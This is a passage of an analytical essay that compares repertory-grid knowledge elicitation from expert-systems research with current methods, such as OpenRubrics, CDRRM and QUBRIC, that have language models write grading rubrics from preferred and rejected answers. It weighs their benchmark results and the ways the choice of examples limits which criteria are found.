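Large grids also tended to mix levels of abstraction. If the travel adviser listed "Paris", "Bangkok" and "a beach holiday" together, "warm in January" would fit the cities, but a beach holiday could be somewhere warm or somewhere cold. Kelly's idea of a range of convenience had already implied that such a construct shouldn't apply to everything in the grid. A program that required a rating in every cell would make the adviser rate the beach holiday anyway, and would then derive a rule from that rating.

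Boose and his colleague Jeffrey Bradshaw tried to deal with size and abstraction by arranging grids in hierarchies, first in a prototype called NeoETS and then in its successor, AQUINAS. With a hierarchy, the adviser could compare kinds of holiday in one grid and beach resorts in another, using different constructs for each. A consultation could work down from the general grid to the specific one. AQUINAS also accepted different kinds of data, so the adviser could enter a distance in kilometres instead of rating it from 1 to 5. It could keep several experts' views separate or combine them. It let experts test a knowledge base while building it and advised them on what to do next.

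The hierarchy helped with problems that divide neatly. It did not supply missing causes, and the expert still had to decide where to divide the problem, which is difficult and takes expertise itself. Later tools used the grid as one component among several. Bradshaw and colleagues describe systems that combined grids with concept maps, which show how ideas relate to one another, and with tables for exploring possible designs.

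### Why expert systems fell short

Grids remained popular with knowledge engineers into the 1990s, but the expert-systems industry doesn't seem to have grown as people had hoped. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, reproduces a 1985 forecast that the market for expert systems would grow about elevenfold by 1990. Gaines looked up the companies on a list of more than 60 expert-system products and found that most no longer existed. Most of the survivors had moved into online commerce.

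Some critics blame rules. Shaw and Gaines consider the deepest analysis to be Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's, which draws on the philosopher Wittgenstein's argument that any course of action can be interpreted as agreeing with a rule. The Dreyfuses concluded that a system built from rules could never fully reproduce what an expert does. By Shaw and Gaines's account, the expert systems researcher William Clancey objected instead that people produce their behaviour on the spot rather than running through rules stored in the brain, so knowledge is a capacity to adapt that no written representation can replace.

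Both arguments may be right about people and still not explain what happened to the industry. PUFF matched its expert's diagnoses closely, whether or not the expert thought in rules. Gaines gives a later example from a fermentation plant at the drug company Eli Lilly, where an expert called Phil checked the fermentors. Within a few weeks, Phil was satisfied that the expert system reached the same conclusions he would, and it saved him 40 hours a month. When it found a problem or was unsure, it paged Phil or an assistant. If rules were hopeless in principle, the system should not have worked so well. The Dreyfuses' argument is stronger for cases outside a program's usual range, which the Lilly system handed back to a person.

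Shaw and Gaines criticize the rules more narrowly, for being static and brittle. They think grid tools produced rules only because the available software required them. Their alternative, WebGrid, stores the grid itself and generates rules on request. If it gets a case wrong, the expert corrects the answer and adds the case to the grid, and WebGrid uses it the next time it generates rules.

Shaw and Gaines illustrate what fixed rules lose with an imagined child who has learned that her mother smiles when the child behaves well and frowns when she is naughty. A rule-learning program might record that good behaviour leads to a smile. The child can also reason backwards from a smile to work out whether something new counts as good behaviour. But the same experiences support the rule in both directions, and a program could record both. The better argument for WebGrid is that it keeps the examples,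 so a new one can overturn an old conclusion. Shaw and Gaines don't compare it with a rule-based system that somebody keeps up to date, and they have an interest in the answer because they built WebGrid.

The commercial explanations are less profound, but I would not want to lose them behind the philosophy.

 

Gaines argues that much of the technology survived under other names. He describes a "Michie effect", named after the AI pioneer Donald Michie, in which people stop regarding a program as artificial intelligence once they understand how it solves a problem. Neuron Data, the company behind Nexpert, became Blaze Software and sold its tools for managing "business rules", which let managers state company procedures in their own terms. Other technologies met some of the demand for expert systems. Companies short of skilled staff could train more people online, and the web made it much easier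 to find a human expert or something one had written.

The Michie effect explains the disappearance of the companies well, but it is a convenient theory for a founder of the field, because almost any decline can be read as a success under it. It also doesn't explain why so many customers did not buy expert systems in the first place. Shaw and Gaines say the systems proved much harder to program than anyone had expected. That is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of prototypes that took an hour or less each. Either the first prototype was never the slow part, or the tools did not reach the people who needed them, which Boose and Gaines complained about in 1989.

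The second possibility seems likely to be at least half of the explanation. A prototype covers the cases its expert thought of, and somebody then has to find and correct its mistakes and keep it up to date with the field. Static rules make this upkeep necessary, so the complaints about rules and cost are partly the same. WebGrid makes each correction easier, but a person still has to notice that an answer is wrong and know the right one. At Eli Lilly, Phil and many of the plant's other experienced fermentation staff took early retirement in 1993.

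## How language models write criteria from preferred and rejected answers

A grid interview takes an hour or two of an expert's time. Developers of language models are more likely to have many preference pairs, in which somebody has chosen one of two answers without giving a reason. In contrastive rubric generation, a language model receives the prompt and both answers and writes what makes the preferred one better. Developers turn these differences into a rubric, and usually train a second model to write similar rubrics for new prompts.

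Researchers could skip the comparison and ask a model what a good answer to the prompt would look like. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this produces general qualities such as clarity and completeness, which two competing answers may both have. Builders of expert systems saw the same problem in the terms that experts listed freely, and used triads to avoid it.

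### Earlier work on inferring principles

The idea of recovering written standards from preference pairs slightly predates the rubrics. In constitutional AI, developers write a short list of principles and a language model judges answers by them. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) instead derived the principles from existing preferences. They gave a model one preference pair at a time and asked for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Because many pairs produced nearly the same principle, they grouped similar ones and kept one from each group. A model then applied each remaining principle to every pair, voting for the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant". The final list contained the principles that produced the votes best matching the preference labels.

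In the most informative test, the researchers reversed every label in a set of human judgements of chatbot answers, so that the worse answer counted as the preferred one. A language model would not have these preferences by default. Without principles, GPT-4o's choices matched 27% of the reversed labels. With principles inferred from 65 training pairs, they matched 66% of the labels on 65 new pairs. On the original labels, GPT-4o did no better with principles than without them, but its default choices already matched most of those labels.

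Findeis and colleagues wrote one list of criteria for a whole dataset. Other developers wanted a separate rubric for each prompt, because a good condolence letter and a good legal memo have little in common. In Rubrics as Rewards, a model writes criteria for a single task without comparing any attempts at it. *ARBOR* (2026), which trains models to search for information, uses a version of this approach as a baseline, in which the model writes five to ten criteria from only a question and its correct answer. OpenRubrics, a dataset and method from October 2025, instead derives a rubric for each prompt from preferred and rejected answers.

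### The procedure in OpenRubrics

Call the prompt *x*, the preferred answer *y*⁺, the rejected answer *y*⁻ and the rubric *R*, which is a list of criteria *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Collect prompts that each have a *y*⁺ and a *y*⁻, or a longer list of answers ranked from best to worst.
2. Give a language model the prompt and the ranked answers, and have it write *R*.
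3. Have a judge model compare the answers using *R*, and discard *R* if the result contradicts the known preference.
4. Train a smaller model, the rubric generator, to write *R* when it sees only *x*.
5. For a new prompt, have the generator write a rubric and a judge model apply it to the answers.

Most of the elicitation happens in step 2, which OpenRubrics divides into three parts. The model first copies out the prompt's explicit demands, such as a word limit, and marks them as hard rules. It then lists specific reasons why the preferred answer is better, for example that it correctly called Zeus a myth. Finally, it must restate each reason as a principle that would apply to any subject, so a criterion that still mentions Zeus is invalid.

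The developers used GPT-4.1-Mini to write the rubrics and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to check them. The collection has about 35,600 examples covering general conversation, science and medicine. They then trained versions of Qwen-3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, as the rubric generator and the judge, and called the pair Rubric-RM.

One example is a prompt for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. The first answer describes, in one paragraph, a powerful woman with a deep voice and piercing eyes. The second has more imagery but exceeds the limit and goes off topic with what looks like a quiz question. Two competing judge models chose the second answer for its detail. Rubric-RM wrote seven criteria, including the paragraph limit. Its judge must first identify and check the most important objective criterion, so it chose the first answer.

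This result supports using rubrics, but it is weak evidence that comparing preferred and rejected answers helps a model write them. The paragraph limit was in the prompt, so a model could have found it without comparing any answers. The other criteria in the example, such as originality and coherence, are ones a model tends to list anyway.

### How the consistency filter works

Step 3 is the consistency filter. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, whose method builds on OpenRubrics, write the test as a function that equals 1 for a rubric worth keeping and 0 for one to discard:

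keep(*R*) = 1 if Judge(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻ | *R*) = *l*, and 0 otherwise

Here *l* is the known preference label, and the vertical bar means the judge must decide by the rubric. Suppose a patient asks about a three-day headache. Physicians preferred answer A, which mentions warning signs that call for emergency care, over answer B, which is longer and describes six kinds of headache. If the rubric is "states when to seek emergency care", the judge picks A and the filter keeps the rubric. If the rubric is "covers the subject in depth", the judge probably picks B and the filter removes the rubric.

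The filter accepts or rejects the rubric as a whole, so a useless criterion can pass alongside useful ones. A rubric with both of those criteria passes if the judge gives more weight to the first. As with PUFF's rules, a criterion that agrees with the physicians' choice may not be the reason they made it.

Findeis and colleagues used a stricter test. They scored each principle separately over all the pairs, subtracting the number it got wrong from the number it got right. A principle that is right on 120 pairs and wrong on 80 scores 40, regardless of how many other pairs it doesn't apply to. By default they also dropped any principle that was relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, so a principle had to work on pairs other than the one that suggested it. This would be a bad rule for rubrics tied to one prompt, where a criterion may matter a great deal but apply to almost no other prompts.

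### How much OpenRubrics improved judging

The usual test for a judge or reward model is its accuracy on preference pairs, or how often it picks the answer labelled as better in the benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter version of Rubric-RM averaged 68.5% over a range of benchmarks, compared with 61.7% for RM-R1-7B, the best competing judge of about the same size. A majority vote over five runs raised Rubric-RM's average to 71.2%, close to the 71.7% of a version of RM-R1 twice its size.

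The gains were uneven. On FollowBench, which tests whether answers follow instructions, Rubric-RM scored 73.1% and an older judge, JudgeLRM-7B, scored 79.8%, although Rubric-RM's developers describe it as substantially better on that test. When Gemini judged answers with rubrics from GPT-4.1-Mini, its average score rose from 64.9% to 71.3%, but its score on the ordinary chat questions in the RewardBench benchmark fell from 89.6% to 79.6%.

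To show that training mattered, the developers had an untrained Qwen-3-8B write rubrics and judge by them. It averaged 58.9%, almost ten points below Rubric-RM. The gap was larger on medical questions, where it scored 51.8% and Rubric-RM scored 68.3%. The developers attribute the gain to the contrast between preferred and rejected answers and to the filter. But Rubric-RM was also trained to write rubrics and judge with them, which could explain some or all of the gain. A fairer test would train two models on the same number of rubrics, with only one model's rubrics coming from comparing answers.

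### Profiling each answer first

Liu and colleagues thought that OpenRubrics asked for too much in one step. Most of its examples had at least seven criteria, many of them overlapping or irrelevant. As a check, they removed criteria at random from the training data and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy started at 95.65% and never fell by more than 0.42 points, so the extra criteria were evidently not needed to predict these preferences. They may still have described things that people care about, since several good qualities often occur in the same answer.

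CDRRM examines each answer separately before comparing the two. A large model, Qwen3-235B, starts from eight possible dimensions: following instructions, coverage, factual accuracy, format, logical consistency, safety, conciseness and completeness. It picks the relevant ones, judges whether the answer passes, partly passes or fails on each, and rates the severity of any fault from 0 to 3. For every finding, it must quote the answer, or at least point to the place, and identify the part of the prompt that makes the finding relevant. It may not add its own requirements, or call an answer "more professional" unless the prompt asks for that.

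The large model then receives both profiles and writes as few pass-or-fail rules as it needs to separate the answers. It may add subjective principles only where the rules can't separate them. It is told not to assume from any label which answer is better, although the "expected winner" field in the form it has to fill in already says "A". Rubrics that pass the consistency filter become training data for a smaller generator.

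In one example, the prompt asks for a C++ function with the odd name int_to_mini_romank, which converts numbers to Roman numerals. The rejected answer left off the final "k". A judge without a rubric mistook the correct name for a typo and chose the rejected answer. A rubric written without profiles covered the numerals and the syntax but not the name, and the judge again chose wrongly. CDRRM's first rule was that the function must have exactly the requested name. Reading the prompt closely would also have revealed this rule, but comparing the answers showed that it was the one that distinguished them.

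However, quoting evidence doesn't guarantee a sound criterion. Another prompt is the question of whether JavaScript is a front-end or back-end language. The preferred answer is short, and the rejected one breaks off mid-sentence. CDRRM reasonably wrote a rule against unfinished answers. Its second rule required a clear conclusion about JavaScript's dual nature, which the question doesn't require. The judge then found that the rejected answer had no conclusion, although its last lines begin with "In summary" and say that JavaScript excels in both roles. Since the judge still picked the preferred answer, a rubric like this would pass the filter.

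The trained generator's input also differs. OpenRubrics trains it to write *R* from *x* alone, while CDRRM gives it *x* and both answers, without a label, even when judging new pairs. Including the answers probably makes the rubrics sharper, but it also means that the criteria applied to an answer can change depending on which answer it is paired with. If a policy model produces four answers to one prompt, CDRRM could produce a different rubric for each of the six possible pairs, while OpenRubrics can use one rubric for all four answers and store it for later. A generator that is given both answers may also, in effect, pick the better one first and then write criteria that favor it.

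CDRRM averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks (RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB), using 3,000 pairs to train the generator and an 8-billion-parameter model with no further training as the judge. RM-R1-32B, a rubric-based model with four times as many parameters, averaged 83.5%. Adding more pairs barely helped, as the average was 85.6% with 1,000 pairs and 86.0% with 12,000. The biggest improvement was on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer often has the more impressive style. CDRRM scored 81.1% there, compared with 71.9% for the best earlier rubric-based model.

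Liu and colleagues list CDRRM at 86.1% on the whole of RM-Bench and Rubric-RM, the OpenRubrics model, at 62.2%, but OpenRubrics reports that 62.2% for the chat questions only. The scores on RewardBench's harder chat questions are easier to compare. Rubric-RM scored 73.0% and CDRRM 86.5%, though CDRRM had a much larger teacher and had access to the answers when it wrote its rubrics.

### Does the contrast itself help?

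Liu and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. They tested three versions, all using the same 8-billion-parameter model.

| Version | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Rubric written in one step | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Rubric written from profiles | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

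Profiling added 6.8 points on average and 11.1 on RM-Bench, where a one-step rubric was almost no better than no rubric. This is strong evidence for profiling but weaker evidence for contrast, because the one-step rubric also seems to have been written with both answers available. It lacked the slow, separate examination of each answer.

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of changing the question a model answers when it writes criteria. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, collects criteria from preference pairs into a shared bank of about 1,000 and learns which six to use for a given prompt. Normally, a model adds to the bank by looking at a pair and answering "what rubric tells these two apart". When it instead answered "what makes a good response" in an ablation, accuracy fell 9.3 points, from 82.8% to 73.5%, on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs chosen because superficial features often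 mislead judges. This large drop is the clearest measurement of how much the contrast question helps.

Even so, contrast accounts for less than half of the method's advantage. Without the contrast question, the method still scored 14.5 points higher than the same judge using rubrics it wrote from the prompt alone (59.0%). That version kept the rest of the method, including weights fitted to more than 30,000 preference pairs. The advantage also depends on the benchmark. On three more general benchmarks, the full method averaged 87.2% and the same judge with no rubric averaged 87.0%. Contrast seems to help most when the answers are close or the worse one looks better.

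Some evidence suggests that the examples matter independently of how the question is worded. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) improves a rubric over several rounds by proposing changes and comparing the old and new versions using synthetic answers written to satisfy each one. When the model compared only the rubrics' text, average accuracy over nine test sets fell from 79.24% to 74.28%. MYCIN's experts had likewise found it hard to judge a new rule in isolation.

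### Comparison with a grid interview

Contrastive rubric generation and the repertory grid both start with examples and end with statements of how those examples differ, but almost all the steps in between are different.

| Step | Grid interview | OpenRubrics and CDRRM |
|---|---|---|
| Choose examples | Three at a time, from a set of about a dozen | Usually two answers to one prompt |
| Say which is better | Later, if at all | Before the comparison starts |
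| Name the difference | The expert | A language model |
| Name the opposite | The interviewer asks for it | Nobody asks for it |
| Apply it to other examples | The expert rates them all | The judge checks the same pair |
| Correct mistakes | The expert revises ratings or wording | The filter discards the rubric |

The most obvious difference between a triad and a preference pair is the number of examples, but it is probably the least important. With a triad, the expert decides which two examples belong together, whereas a preference label has already divided the pair into better and worse. Some grid interviewers also used pairs, which risked producing distinctions that applied to few other examples. OpenRubrics addresses this risk by requiring general principles, and it can also use ranked lists of more than two answers.

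Criteria can be too general, though. For a question about whether capturing carbon dioxide from the air is a good investment, Rubric-RM's criteria included being easy to understand, well organised and free of factual errors. These are reasonable, but they would suit almost any question and are close to what a model would have written without comparing answers. CDRRM makes a better compromise by allowing names and numbers in a rule when the prompt itself requires them.

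Starting with a verdict saves some work because nobody has to ask which side of a contrast the expert prefers. But the model then looks only for reasons the preferred answer won. If the rejected answer was kinder but got a dose wrong, kindness may never become a criterion, even though the physician noticed and valued it. Looking only at differences also misses what both answers did well. *QUBRIC* (2026) tries to address this by having the model also turn content common to both answers into criteria.

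The missing opposite pole matters only for some criteria. "Fewer than two paragraphs" is clear without one, but "concise" is not, because the person may have been contrasting it with padding or with accurate but unnecessary detail. One of the human-written rubrics that Sun and colleagues used for comparison shows how stating the contrast can help. A student had asked for help polishing a self-introduction for graduate school, and one answer gave four suggestions while the other gave a rewritten text. The human criterion was that the answer "returns a revised self-introduction, not an analysis", which clearly favours the rewritten text. The automated bank's criteria about clear bullet points and coherence favoured the suggestions.

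This would be fairly easy to fix, because CDRRM's profile of the rejected answer already records what that answer did, with a quotation. The model could add this to the criterion as the other pole. The rule about the function name might then read "uses the exact name requested, rather than a more standard-looking one", so a judge would know to avoid the mistake that the judge without a rubric made.

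A more serious difference is that the model explains a choice that someone else made. A model shown only how Janet and Mary grouped their school subjects would have had to guess their reasons. OpenRubrics prints its carbon-capture example twice, with the same two answers but different rubrics. One rubric mainly requires a quotation from a recent source, and the preferred answer wins partly because its source is newer. The other mainly requires a clear position on the investment, and the rejected answer loses because it doesn't take one. Both rubrics pick the preferred answer, but whoever chose that answer had no input into either rubric.

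The inferred principles also depend on which model infers them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared lists of principles that language models had inferred from preferences. Votes based on different lists agreed 81% of the time when the lists came from the same model and 73% when they came from different models. So even the same model can produce different explanations, and changing models adds disagreement that doesn't come from the people whose preferences were used.

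Sometimes no human expert chose the preferred answers. UltraFeedback, one of the collections behind OpenRubrics, consists of feedback from AI, so a rubric inferred from it is one model's account of another model's choices. Such a rubric could still be useful, but it can't recover an expert's standards.

Experts also give false accounts of their own decisions, but they can say when a proposed criterion had nothing to do with their choice. Nobody can do this in OpenRubrics or CDRRM. *C2* (2026) gives part of this job to the judge, which first labels a rubric as helpful or misleading and ignores it if it is misleading.

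The other serious difference is that OpenRubrics and CDRRM don't fill in a full table. In a grid, the expert applies each construct to every example, which can expose a mistake, as it did when Bill rated his managers. OpenRubrics and CDRRM don't test a rubric this way before it becomes training data. The judge applies it to the same answers it was written from, where it is most likely to seem right.

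Findeis and colleagues came closer to a grid by collecting a vote for every principle on every pair. Their "not relevant" option serves the same purpose as Kelly's range of convenience and avoids the ambiguous middle rating of Shaw's 1980 programs. Sun and colleagues also score every pair on every criterion in their bank. If answer A passes a criterion and B fails it, A gets 1 point, plus another 0.25 if the judge prefers A on that criterion. If both pass, A can get only the 0.25. Scores range from −1.25 to 1.25. A criterion that rarely helps to explain the preferences can drop out of the bank.

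Support Vector Rubrics looks for pairs of answers that its current criteria rank wrongly or barely rank correctly, and has a model propose new criteria for those pairs. This resembles KITTEN's request for a construct that would separate two closely matched managers. The method also has a model write new answers that are plausible but worse than the preferred one, to expose gaps in its bank of criteria. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points when the method used all pairs instead of only the difficult ones, and by 3.8 points when it left out the model-written answers.

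The finished bank was right on 82.8% of the pairs, nearly matching the 83.1% for rubrics that people had written for each pair separately. But on 307 pairs (26.8%), only one of the two was right, and a knowledge engineer would have taken those disagreements back to the expert.

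## How the choice of examples limits the criteria found

People comparing examples can only name differences between those examples. If an editor compares three reports that all quote their sources accurately, accurate quotation probably won't come up, even though the editor would reject a report that misquoted a source. A language model that compares two answers has the same problem. The problem's severity depends on how common a trait is among the examples.

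### How often a comparison shows a trait

Suppose that a share *p* of a large pool of reports misquotes a source, and an interviewer draws three reports at random. Misquotation can come up as a difference only if it splits the triad, meaning that one or two of the three reports do it. All three do it with probability *p*³ and none does with probability (1 − *p*)³, so the chance of a split is

1 − *p*³ − (1 − *p*)³ = 3*p*(1 − *p*)

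A random pair splits when exactly one of the two reports has the trait, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The table also gives the number of comparisons needed for a 95% chance of at least one split.

| Share with the trait | Triad splits | Pair splits | Triads needed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 3 | 5 |
| 20% | 48% | 32% | 5 | 8 |
| 10% | 27% | 18% | 10 | 16 |
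| 2% | 5.9% | 3.9% | 50 | 75 |

For a trait that 2% of reports have, the editor would have to read 150 reports either way, so triads save no reading. The formulas also give the same result for *p* and 1 − *p*, so a virtue that 98% of reports share is as hard to find as a fault that 2% share. If every report has the virtue, no number of comparisons will reveal it.

These figures assume, unrealistically, that the interviewer draws new reports independently each time and that the editor notices and names every split. A grid interview uses the same dozen or so elements throughout, and a random dozen has a 78% chance of containing no report with the 2% trait, in which case none of the 220 possible triads can reveal it. If one report in the dozen has the trait, it appears in a quarter of the triads, so a handful of triads will probably be enough to reveal it. Choosing the dozen well therefore matters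 much more than comparing many triads.

The assumption about noticing may be even less accurate. Reports differ in many ways, and an expert usually names one difference per triad. If there were ten differences and the editor picked one at random, the chance of naming the rare trait would drop from 5.9% to 0.6% per triad, and it would take about 500 triads instead of 50. Editors don't pick at random, and a misquotation may stand out, but a subtle fault in a report with several obvious ones could easily take 500 triads to come up.

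### Getting the same constructs twice

Grid users had some evidence that the choice of elements didn't matter much. Kelly cited work by Hunt, whose students named acquaintances for two different lists of roles. About 70% of their constructs were the same for both lists. Hunt also found that 40 triads drawn from 20 people brought out nearly every construct a person could express. In 1961 Fjeld and Landfield repeated Kelly's test after two weeks and got correlations near 0.80, even when people named different acquaintances the second time.

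Yorke's doctoral thesis critiquing the method, *The Repertory Grid* (1983), describes the 0.80 in two ways. One chapter describes it as a measure of how well people repeated their constructs, and another as a measure of how consistently they assigned acquaintances to the poles, with 83% agreement. If the second description is right, the figure is little evidence of whether people would think of the same constructs again.

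Several psychologists took these results to mean that the interview samples a person's constructs fairly. Yorke objected that consistent results can still be unrepresentative. All the guns at fairgrounds may have slightly bent barrels, but it doesn't follow that gun makers can't produce a straight one. Kelly's list of roles did not include a policeman, so both sessions could miss a construct that a person used mainly about the police.

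Hunt's 70% overlap would estimate how complete each session was if every construct had the same chance of coming up and the two sessions were independent. But constructs that neither list can bring out make each session less complete without changing the overlap.

Yorke's own interviews suggest that the missing constructs can be important. The 14 teachers were in their probationary year, and their head teachers would decide at the end of it whether they were satisfactory. Keeping control of a class was crucial to passing, and in a laboratory it also mattered for safety. Yorke supplied 15 aspects of science teaching as elements, including practical exercises and outside visits. Of the 27 grids collected over the year, only two contained a construct about control.

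One of those two probably included a control construct because a colleague's class next door was noisy. When Yorke interviewed the same teacher again in a quiet classroom, control did not come up, although the teacher had just taken a pupil to the deputy head for punishment. The teacher later mentioned having serious discipline problems.

The choice of elements may partly explain the omission, since they were kinds of activity rather than particular lessons. If the teachers had compared an orderly lesson with two chaotic ones, they would probably have brought up control quite quickly. Yorke considered other explanations, such as that the teachers thought the interview was about the aims of science teaching, and didn't treat the result as conclusive. But it does show that experts can leave out something they worry about every day.

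Stopping the interview early adds to the risk. In these grids, the construct that mattered most to the teacher came up in the first third of the interview 8 times, in the middle third 12 times and in the last third 16 times. (These add up to more than 27 because of ties.) The increase could easily be chance, but even an equal split would put two-thirds of the most important constructs after the first third. Bell and Keen had proposed stopping when the average correlation between elements stabilizes. Yorke rejected this rule because a construct can matter a great deal to someone without changing the pattern of ratings.

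People also rate things differently on different days. Yorke reviewed studies in which people filled in a grid twice and put the typical correlation at around 0.60, but individuals in one study ranged from −0.56 to 0.93. In *The Reliability and Validity of Structural Measures Derived from Repertory Grids*, Smith (2000) reported a better result from 20 primary school teachers. Their patterns of relationships between constructs had an average stability of 0.77 over a year.

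The kind of element seems to affect this too. Yorke had 17 teachers rate pupils, specific teaching situations or general descriptions of teaching, and then repeat the ratings a week later. The ratings of pupils were significantly more stable than the others. This is a good reason to have an expert compare actual reports instead of descriptions of types of report, although the test was small and found no clear difference between specific and general situations.

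### Examples that don't belong together

The easiest way to get more variation is to break Easterby-Smith's rule by mixing different kinds of elements, but this tends to produce worse constructs. *Element selection*, in the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, notes that the elements determine the type of construct produced.

Yorke describes how a researcher called Pope asked student teachers to list things that came to mind about teaching. The lists mixed different kinds of things, and one included chalk, the headmaster, worry and a sense of achievement. Some students found such elements hard to compare, and their constructs were often few and very general. A condolence letter, a legal memo and a sonnet would cause similar trouble, because their obvious differences have nothing to do with how good they are.

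Elements of the same kind can also differ in how well the expert knows them. Yorke tried out a grid called TARGET, which had three familiar elements (the respondent, an effective teacher and an ineffective one) and eleven short video clips of strangers teaching. Despite having experience in training teachers, Yorke distinguished the strangers by superficial features such as physical appearance. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a specialist given half an hour to compare many unfamiliar answers may also rely on superficial differences.

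Even a well-matched set can produce a construct with a narrow range of convenience, meaning that it applies to few elements. "Interested in car maintenance – interested in home decorating" might separate two men and apply to nobody else in the grid. In his procedure, Kelly assumed that every construct fitted every element. Yorke let the science teachers say when a construct didn't fit, and 2.7% of the 11,220 cells were empty, mostly for that reason. Olson, another researcher who also used classroom activities, had about 10% missing.

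Yorke thought that 2.7% was too low. Some teachers wanted to describe practical exercises in terms of manual skill, but the scale ran from visual to verbal, and a rating in the middle hid the fact that the scale didn't fit. In *A Manual for Repertory Grid Technique*, Fransella, Bell and Bannister (2004) admit that they may seem obsessed with range of convenience, but explain that they have spent many years helping people whose grids went wrong because they didn't know the basic requirements.

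A rubric written for a single prompt mostly avoids this problem, since every answer it scores responds to the same question. But a narrow set of examples also varies less. Twelve condolence letters by the same writer, for example, might differ in little except length. The best set probably has examples of one kind, familiar to the expert, that differ widely in quality.

### Choosing examples on purpose

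An interviewer can get those differences by including extreme cases. If three of the editor's twelve reports misquote a source, 61% of the possible triads contain both a report that misquotes and one that doesn't, compared with 25% if only one report misquotes. Including both good and bad elements, as Easterby-Smith advises, creates such contrasts on many traits at once, without anyone having to know the traits in advance. Managers are often reluctant to name a colleague they dislike, so Easterby-Smith suggests asking for "someone you like less", which is easier to answer but presumably gives a weaker contrast.

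A single good example isn't enough. Yorke pointed out that one teacher may succeed by lecturing and keeping strict order, and another by letting pupils investigate for themselves. If the grid has room for only one effective teacher and the expert picks the strict one, strictness and effectiveness will look like the same thing. Including both teachers lets the expert tell the two qualities apart. Bad examples should likewise be bad for different reasons.

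A request for an exception draws on a person's memory instead of a fixed set of examples. The KITTEN program, for example, asked Bill for a manager who would fall at opposite ends of two closely matched constructs. A case that makes up 2% of the pool can come to mind at the first request. But the request has to start from constructs already in the grid, so it is better at separating known criteria than at finding a completely new one.

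Elements that the grid doesn't distinguish are more useful for finding new criteria. Suppose two reports have nearly identical ratings, but the editor would publish one and reject the other. Whatever separates them must be missing from the grid or too coarsely rated. Since the two are alike in most other respects, the editor has fewer other differences to notice. If the interviewer puts them in a triad, the third report should be fairly similar too. If it is very different, the editor will group the first two together and describe how the third differs.

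The choice of triad can steer the answers, and Kelly used this deliberately. To find out how a client thought about threat, he grouped a brother, a former friend and a threatening person. This works if the interviewer already suspects what the client might say. Yorke preferred random triads that used each element equally often, unless there was a strong reason to choose specific triads.

Easterby-Smith's advice against repeating two elements in consecutive triads has some experimental support. Bender tested 60 junior social workers in 1974 and found that triads sharing two people with the previous triad tended to produce less important constructs. Yorke was not very impressed, because the effect was modest for 600 constructs and Bender had counted a construct as important if it followed the main pattern in the ratings. An important but unusual construct might not follow that pattern.

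None of these methods helps if the interviewer has defined the subject too narrowly. Yorke cites Bannister and Bott's clinical study of a married couple with an unsatisfactory sexual relationship. The grids dealt with the relationship but missed a crucial connection with the husband's need for control in his job. Shaw and Gaines wanted a computer to conduct the interview so that the interviewer's ideas wouldn't influence the answers, but a program is no better at detecting that the subject is too narrow. Yorke wants an interviewer who knows the field well to check the grid against conversation and behaviour. That knowledge makes the interviewer more likely to notice a gap, but also to fill it with their own opinion.

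### When language models write the examples

Contrastive rubric generation often compares answers from language models, and answers from one model tend to share its faults. Suppose patients ask about a painkiller that is unsafe in pregnancy, and a model mentions pregnancy in only 2% of its answers. Two answers from that model have a 3.9% chance of differing on whether they mention it. Over 75 prompts about such drugs, at least one pair would probably differ, but a method that writes a separate rubric for each prompt may have only one pair per rubric. If the model never mentions pregnancy, neither generating more answers nor asking physicians which answer they prefer will reveal the missing criterion, because every answer has the same omission.

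*QUBRIC*, a method that researchers at Amazon and Georgia Tech published in June 2026, gets more variation by comparing a stronger model with the policy model, the weaker model that the rubric will help to train. A rubric writer receives one answer from each and turns what the policy's answer lacks into criteria. It also bases criteria on flaws in the policy's answer and explicit demands in the prompt.

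To test the value of the weaker answer, the researchers gave the rubric writer only the stronger one. After training with those rubrics, the policy model scored 71.1 instead of 76.5 on the hard prompts in the ArenaHard benchmark, and 53.9 instead of 58.9 on its creative-writing prompts. The score on the hard prompts was 71.0 before this training, so almost all the improvement there disappeared without the weaker answer. On two other benchmarks, IFEval and MultiChallenge, leaving out the weaker answer changed the score by less than half a point. Contrast evidently helped with difficult open-ended prompts. But the experiment only compared using a weaker answer with using none, so it doesn't show how much better it is to use answers from a stronger and a weaker model than two answers from the same model.

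Using a stronger model doesn't reveal traits that both answers share, but *QUBRIC* also draws criteria from their common content. The rubric writer treats this content as probably essential and gives it the highest weight. If both answers to the painkiller question state the maximum daily dose, stating it becomes a criterion, although looking for differences between the answers would not have produced it. The criterion has little effect on training while every answer meets it, because all answers earn the same reward for it. It becomes useful if the policy model starts leaving out the dose.

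But treating shared content as essential is risky. Two models may both open with a needless disclaimer or give the same outdated dose, and the rubric would then reward the mistake. If both leave out pregnancy, this step won't produce a criterion about it. The published experiments don't test the step separately, so its contribution to the results is unknown.

The prompt also limits which differences can appear. In one of *QUBRIC*'s examples, a user asks what testosterone level is safe in men. A simple rewrite asked instead for the upper limit in a 2018 guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six of the resulting criteria, so none of the criteria separated better answers from worse ones. The researchers then had a model build a realistic scenario around points from strong answers, in which a sports medicine consultant reviews a powerlifter with a testosterone reading of 1,450 ng/dL.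 This time 10 of the 13 criteria separated the answers, including one that checked whether the answer included ruling out natural causes.

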